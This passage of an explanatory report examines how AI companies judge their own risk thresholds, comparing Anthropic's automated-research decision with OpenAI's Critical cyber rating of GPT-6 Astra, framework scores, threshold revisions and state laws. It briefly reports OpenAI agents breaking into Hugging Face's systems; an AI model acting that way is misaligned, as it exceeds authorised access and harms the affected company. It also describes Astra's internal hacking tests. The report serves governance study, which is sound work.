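The November 2 admission is important evidence about internal forecasts because Anthropic recognized an acceleration only in retrospect, even though its employees had the data and did the research themselves. One reason is that much of the data lags behind events. A benchmark trend bends upwards only after the research that produced the better models is finished.

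Anthropic based its November 10 decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So the decision doesn't contradict the previous day's system card, which covered a single model. The July policy allows the company to act on expectations, and doing so also avoids the delay it had just admitted to.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. The company didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted. Without a date and a figure, nobody can score this forecast later, so it can't add to the record of how accurate the company's internal judgements are.

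Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following only those pages would have missed it. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implied, and that it would publish further reports.

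## What this means for risk thresholds that AI companies assess themselves

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It had written the rule and gathered most of the evidence itself, and it then had to decide how to respond. Other AI companies work in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

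### Who decides

The table compares the procedure in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the one OpenAI followed for its GPT-6 Astra model. The OpenAI column draws on the company's *Preparedness Framework* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it; the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | The company, which asked outside experts about the passing scores for some tests |
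| Who gathers the evidence | Its own experts, who also draft the risk report | Its own experts, plus outside testers |
| Who judges it | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide |
| Who can overrule the judgement | The board and trust normally hear of the decision afterwards; they must approve it if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is risky anyway | The leaders can reject the group's recommendation |
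| What outsiders see | A redacted risk report every three to six months, with each redaction marked | A system card, including a summary of a confidential report on safeguards |

The two people who make the final judgement at Anthropic work for the company and presumably have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". The trust can also request a review, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

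It is unclear whether Anthropic's November decision makes outside review required. The review rule applies to models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its decision on its overall pace and on models it expects to build.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic treat cyberattacks. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, a model crosses the threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone is likely to use it for harm. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in February 2026, though it still tests for them. The same model could therefore cross a cyberattack threshold at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind, while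 Anthropic would have no such threshold to apply.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It continued testing the model but paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released Astra with extra safeguards.

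The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own staff. They told Astra to break into a well-protected browser and gave it no advice on how. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the staff then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security lab, got less alarming results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who had only these results might have rated Astra below Critical. Some of the difference could be because OpenAI's staff let Astra use the internet and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without internet access.

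The insiders were therefore more alarmed than the outside tests alone justified, even though a Critical rating was expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. But OpenAI also had a reason to be cautious, because some of its other AI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and missing another warning would have been embarrassing.

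OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. When it rewrote its framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version. A company that chooses its own response can admit that a model has crossed a threshold and still release it. It therefore has less to lose by admitting this and is probably more honest about it, much as German banks' estimates were less flattering when they didn't affect capital requirements. But commercial pressure can then bias the company's judgement of whether its safeguards are good enough.

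Anthropic's policy similarly lists what the company plans to do at each threshold, but presents the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't promise to follow these if other companies don't.

### Scoring and comparing the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons.

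| Part of the framework | Median score | Best score by any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail.

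These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The scoring also involves judgement, and all the authors did the work while at SaferAI, an organization that promotes better risk management. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the guidelines behind the criteria. The results are partly out of date because Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later.

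Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' different wordings with common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they started from expected harm:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. A full calculation would repeat this for each type of attack and adjust for how widely the company releases the model. Regulators could then compare companies by the harm they allow.

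The method worked best for cyberattacks, because researchers have data on past losses and can test models on simulated networks. Even there, many of the inputs were the paper's own guesses, offered only as illustrations. For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to set any number. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against outcomes, a problem that affects all forecasts of catastrophe.

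For automated AI research, they proposed a limit based on how fast AI is improving, which they thought could cover all three companies' thresholds. But a shared limit would be of little use unless the companies also measured that speed the same way. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so two companies using different methods could disagree about whether the same progress meant that the pace had doubled.

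### Where bias can enter a self-assessment

The wording of a threshold matters because the company usually interprets it as well. In April 2026, Anthropic discussed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic said this model and "many models already" gave significant help if the wording was taken literally. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed, because it thought a literal reading did not capture the danger it had meant to describe. That may well be right, but a company can reach this kind of conclusion more easily when it also wrote the rule.

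The company also chooses the respondents, as Anthropic did when it replaced its panel of heavy users with a broader one. The same issue arises when a company asks outsiders for advice. OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts to help set the warning scores for three new biology tests, and Astra fell short of all three. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, for example, the warning score was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI still had to choose the experts and turn their opinions into a single number, and a different panel might have led to a warning score of 0.40, which Astra would have reached.

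Answer options can hide how close a model is to the threshold, as "<50%" did in Anthropic's survey, and so can a statement that the model has not crossed it. In one of Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4.5 with biological protocols multiplied people's scores by 1.97, just under a limit of 2 the company had set in advance. The sample was small and the published result had no confidence interval, so the true figure could easily have been above 2. Anthropic published the 1.97 rather than only reporting that the result was below the threshold, so readers could see how close it was.

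A company can bias the result by checking only the answers it dislikes. Anthropic questioned only the employees whose survey answers implied more risk. OpenAI checked some of Astra's alarming results and some of its reassuring ones. When Astra scored 100% on a hacking test, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the software flaws in training, so the company built a new test from more recent flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. OpenAI also retired a biology test on which Astra had scored a reassuring 0%, partly because a file setting had revealed a clue to earlier versions of the model.

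### Changing the threshold as a model approaches it

A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by changing it. Anthropic revised its policy several times when its models were close to a threshold or had arguably crossed one. The table combines the policy's changelog, Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates, and Anterola and colleagues' account.

| Date | Situation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released that month, had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Its security standard for such models no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders |
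| February 2026 | Anthropic said that ruling out the junior researcher threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like" | Two weeks later, it published a new policy with a threshold based on the pace of AI progress |
| May 2026 | Read literally, the threshold for novel weapons already covered many models | Anthropic narrowed it to models that can replace scarce specialists |
| July 2026 | A week remained before the date that the August risk report would assess | Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated research |

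One would expect this pattern from a company that changes thresholds to avoid being constrained by them, but also from one that discovers a threshold's flaws only when it has to apply it. For example, a company doesn't have to decide what "significant help" means until a model might provide it.

Early thresholds can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024, the company decided that this level of ability didn't justify those safeguards and replaced the automatic requirement with a call for more testing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". If he is right, a company that kept every early threshold would spend time on the wrong dangers.

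The July revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change is reasonable. Suppose that without AI, progress at Anthropic would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI kept it at the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but under the July wording this doesn't count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. The argument is plausible, but the change also removed one way the company could have crossed the threshold. Other parts of the revision made crossing easier, since Anthropic no longer had to wait for a doubling it already expected.

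Critics object to the loss of commitment more than to any particular wording. One critic wrote in a reply to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a policy the company can rewrite at any time depends on trust. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a model is about to break it. He also thinks they should sometimes follow a rule they have come to think is foolish.

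Stelling and colleagues recommend published logs that explain each change, so that outsiders can tell whether it corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic already keeps such a log. It could also publish its verdict on the next model under both the old and the new wording of a threshold. If the verdicts differed, readers would know that the outcome depended on the revision.

### Asking for numbers, anonymously

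No experiment has tested a remedy on an AI company's own threshold decisions, so the evidence for each remedy comes from other settings or single cases.

Asking employees for numerical probabilities is easy and would fix the worst problem with the "<50%" option. It would also let a company score the answers later. But giving numbers doesn't make people better calibrated, as executives' overly narrow forecasts of the stock market showed. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on the format of the question, so a company should ask for them in more than one way.

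If outsiders collected the answers anonymously, employees could share a worrying opinion without their managers knowing it was theirs. The outsiders could also question everyone a second time, not only those who gave alarming answers, and pass on the results without names. Anthropic's anonymous channel for staff handles reports that the company has broken its policy, not opinions about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

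Anonymity would do little to reduce sincere bias like that of the advisers Moore and colleagues studied. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team, and the outsiders would learn secrets they could leak.

### Publishing disagreement

The space shuttle is the best argument for publishing dissent, because NASA's official risk estimate didn't reflect how much more worried its engineers were. Anthropic's policy requires the company to collect internal criticism of each risk report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the public doesn't automatically see it. Even a count of the staff who thought the risk was higher or lower than the report concluded would show readers disagreement that a single verdict leaves out.

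One famous accident can't show how often dissenters are right. Employees who expect the company to publish their objections may also write fewer of them, or write them with the press in mind. The most informative objections may contain details that competitors or criminals could use. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show its full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with normal clearance, because some of the material is too sensitive.

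### Starting safeguards early

A company that uses a safety margin starts safeguards at an estimated risk below the level that worries it. The table uses the earlier example, in which an employee's risk estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a true risk of 0.20 or more calls for safeguards.

| Safeguards start at an estimate of | Employee's bias | Safeguards start when the true risk is 0.25 | Safeguards start when the true risk is 0.15 |
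|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 too low | 16% of the time | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 too low | 84% | 16% |
| 0.10 | None | 99.9% | 84% |

The margin works well if it is about as large as the bias. If the employee has no bias, the margin causes false alarms for most models with a risk of 0.15, and each false alarm could delay a useful product. A company therefore needs some idea of the size and direction of its bias before it chooses a margin.

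Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer to leave room for models to grow before they reached a threshold. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought tests weren't good enough to support a precise figure. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. But uncertainty about the right size is a poor reason to have no buffer, because that uncertainty is why a buffer is useful.

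A company can build in a safety margin without setting a number for it. OpenAI began to tighten security around Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it decided that the model had reached that level. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. It works only if the people who decide what they can "rule out" aren't under pressure to feel confident.

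### Independent assessors and inside access

The best experimental evidence supports using assessors whom the company neither chooses nor pays. The Gujarat reform included both changes and greatly reduced false reports. It is stronger evidence for having independent assessors repeat an AI company's tests than for having them forecast catastrophes.

Anthropic's rules for formal outside reviews cover part of this. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the trust must approve them. But Anthropic still selects them. Central assignment would need someone to run it, such as a regulator, and enough qualified assessors. Anthropic says no established organizations or procedures exist yet for such reviews. Assessors without close ties to a company may also know less about its models, and Irregular's results show that outside tests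 can make a model look less dangerous than the company's own tests do.

Outsiders with inside access can keep more of what insiders know. METR worked at Anthropic and reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company's public report. This is only one case, and its outcome is unknown, but it is the closest available match to the problem. The drawbacks were heavy redactions and METR's dependence on the company for future access.

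Reviews can also arrive too late to affect the decisions they examine, though they can still improve later ones. METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August report on November 5, almost four months after the date that the report assessed. By then Anthropic had newer models. Anthropic asks formal reviewers to comment within 30 days, but its policy doesn't require it to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

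Outside assessors also have a stake in the results. An evaluator may want more work, a campaigning group may want bad news, and a security firm may gain customers when people fear attacks. Using several kinds of assessor would help, as long as they don't all depend on the same company or share the same funders.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law could encourage companies to write vague promises, because it is harder to catch a company breaking them.

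New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Anterola and colleagues note that both states' laws concern catastrophes such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

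In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so a regulator sees it even if the public doesn't. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the European code and California's law. OpenAI's main framework still contains practices that go beyond what the law requires, and a regulator may have less power to enforce those.

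Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because those audits haven't started and California and New York don't require them, companies in all three states for now judge their own thresholds without a compulsory annual audit.

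The usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine and who chooses and pays them. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right. An auditor with the same narrow task could approve a survey with leading questions if the company had followed its own rules in running it. Gujarat had required outside audits for years before the experiment, but the factories chose and paid the auditors, who often reported false readings.
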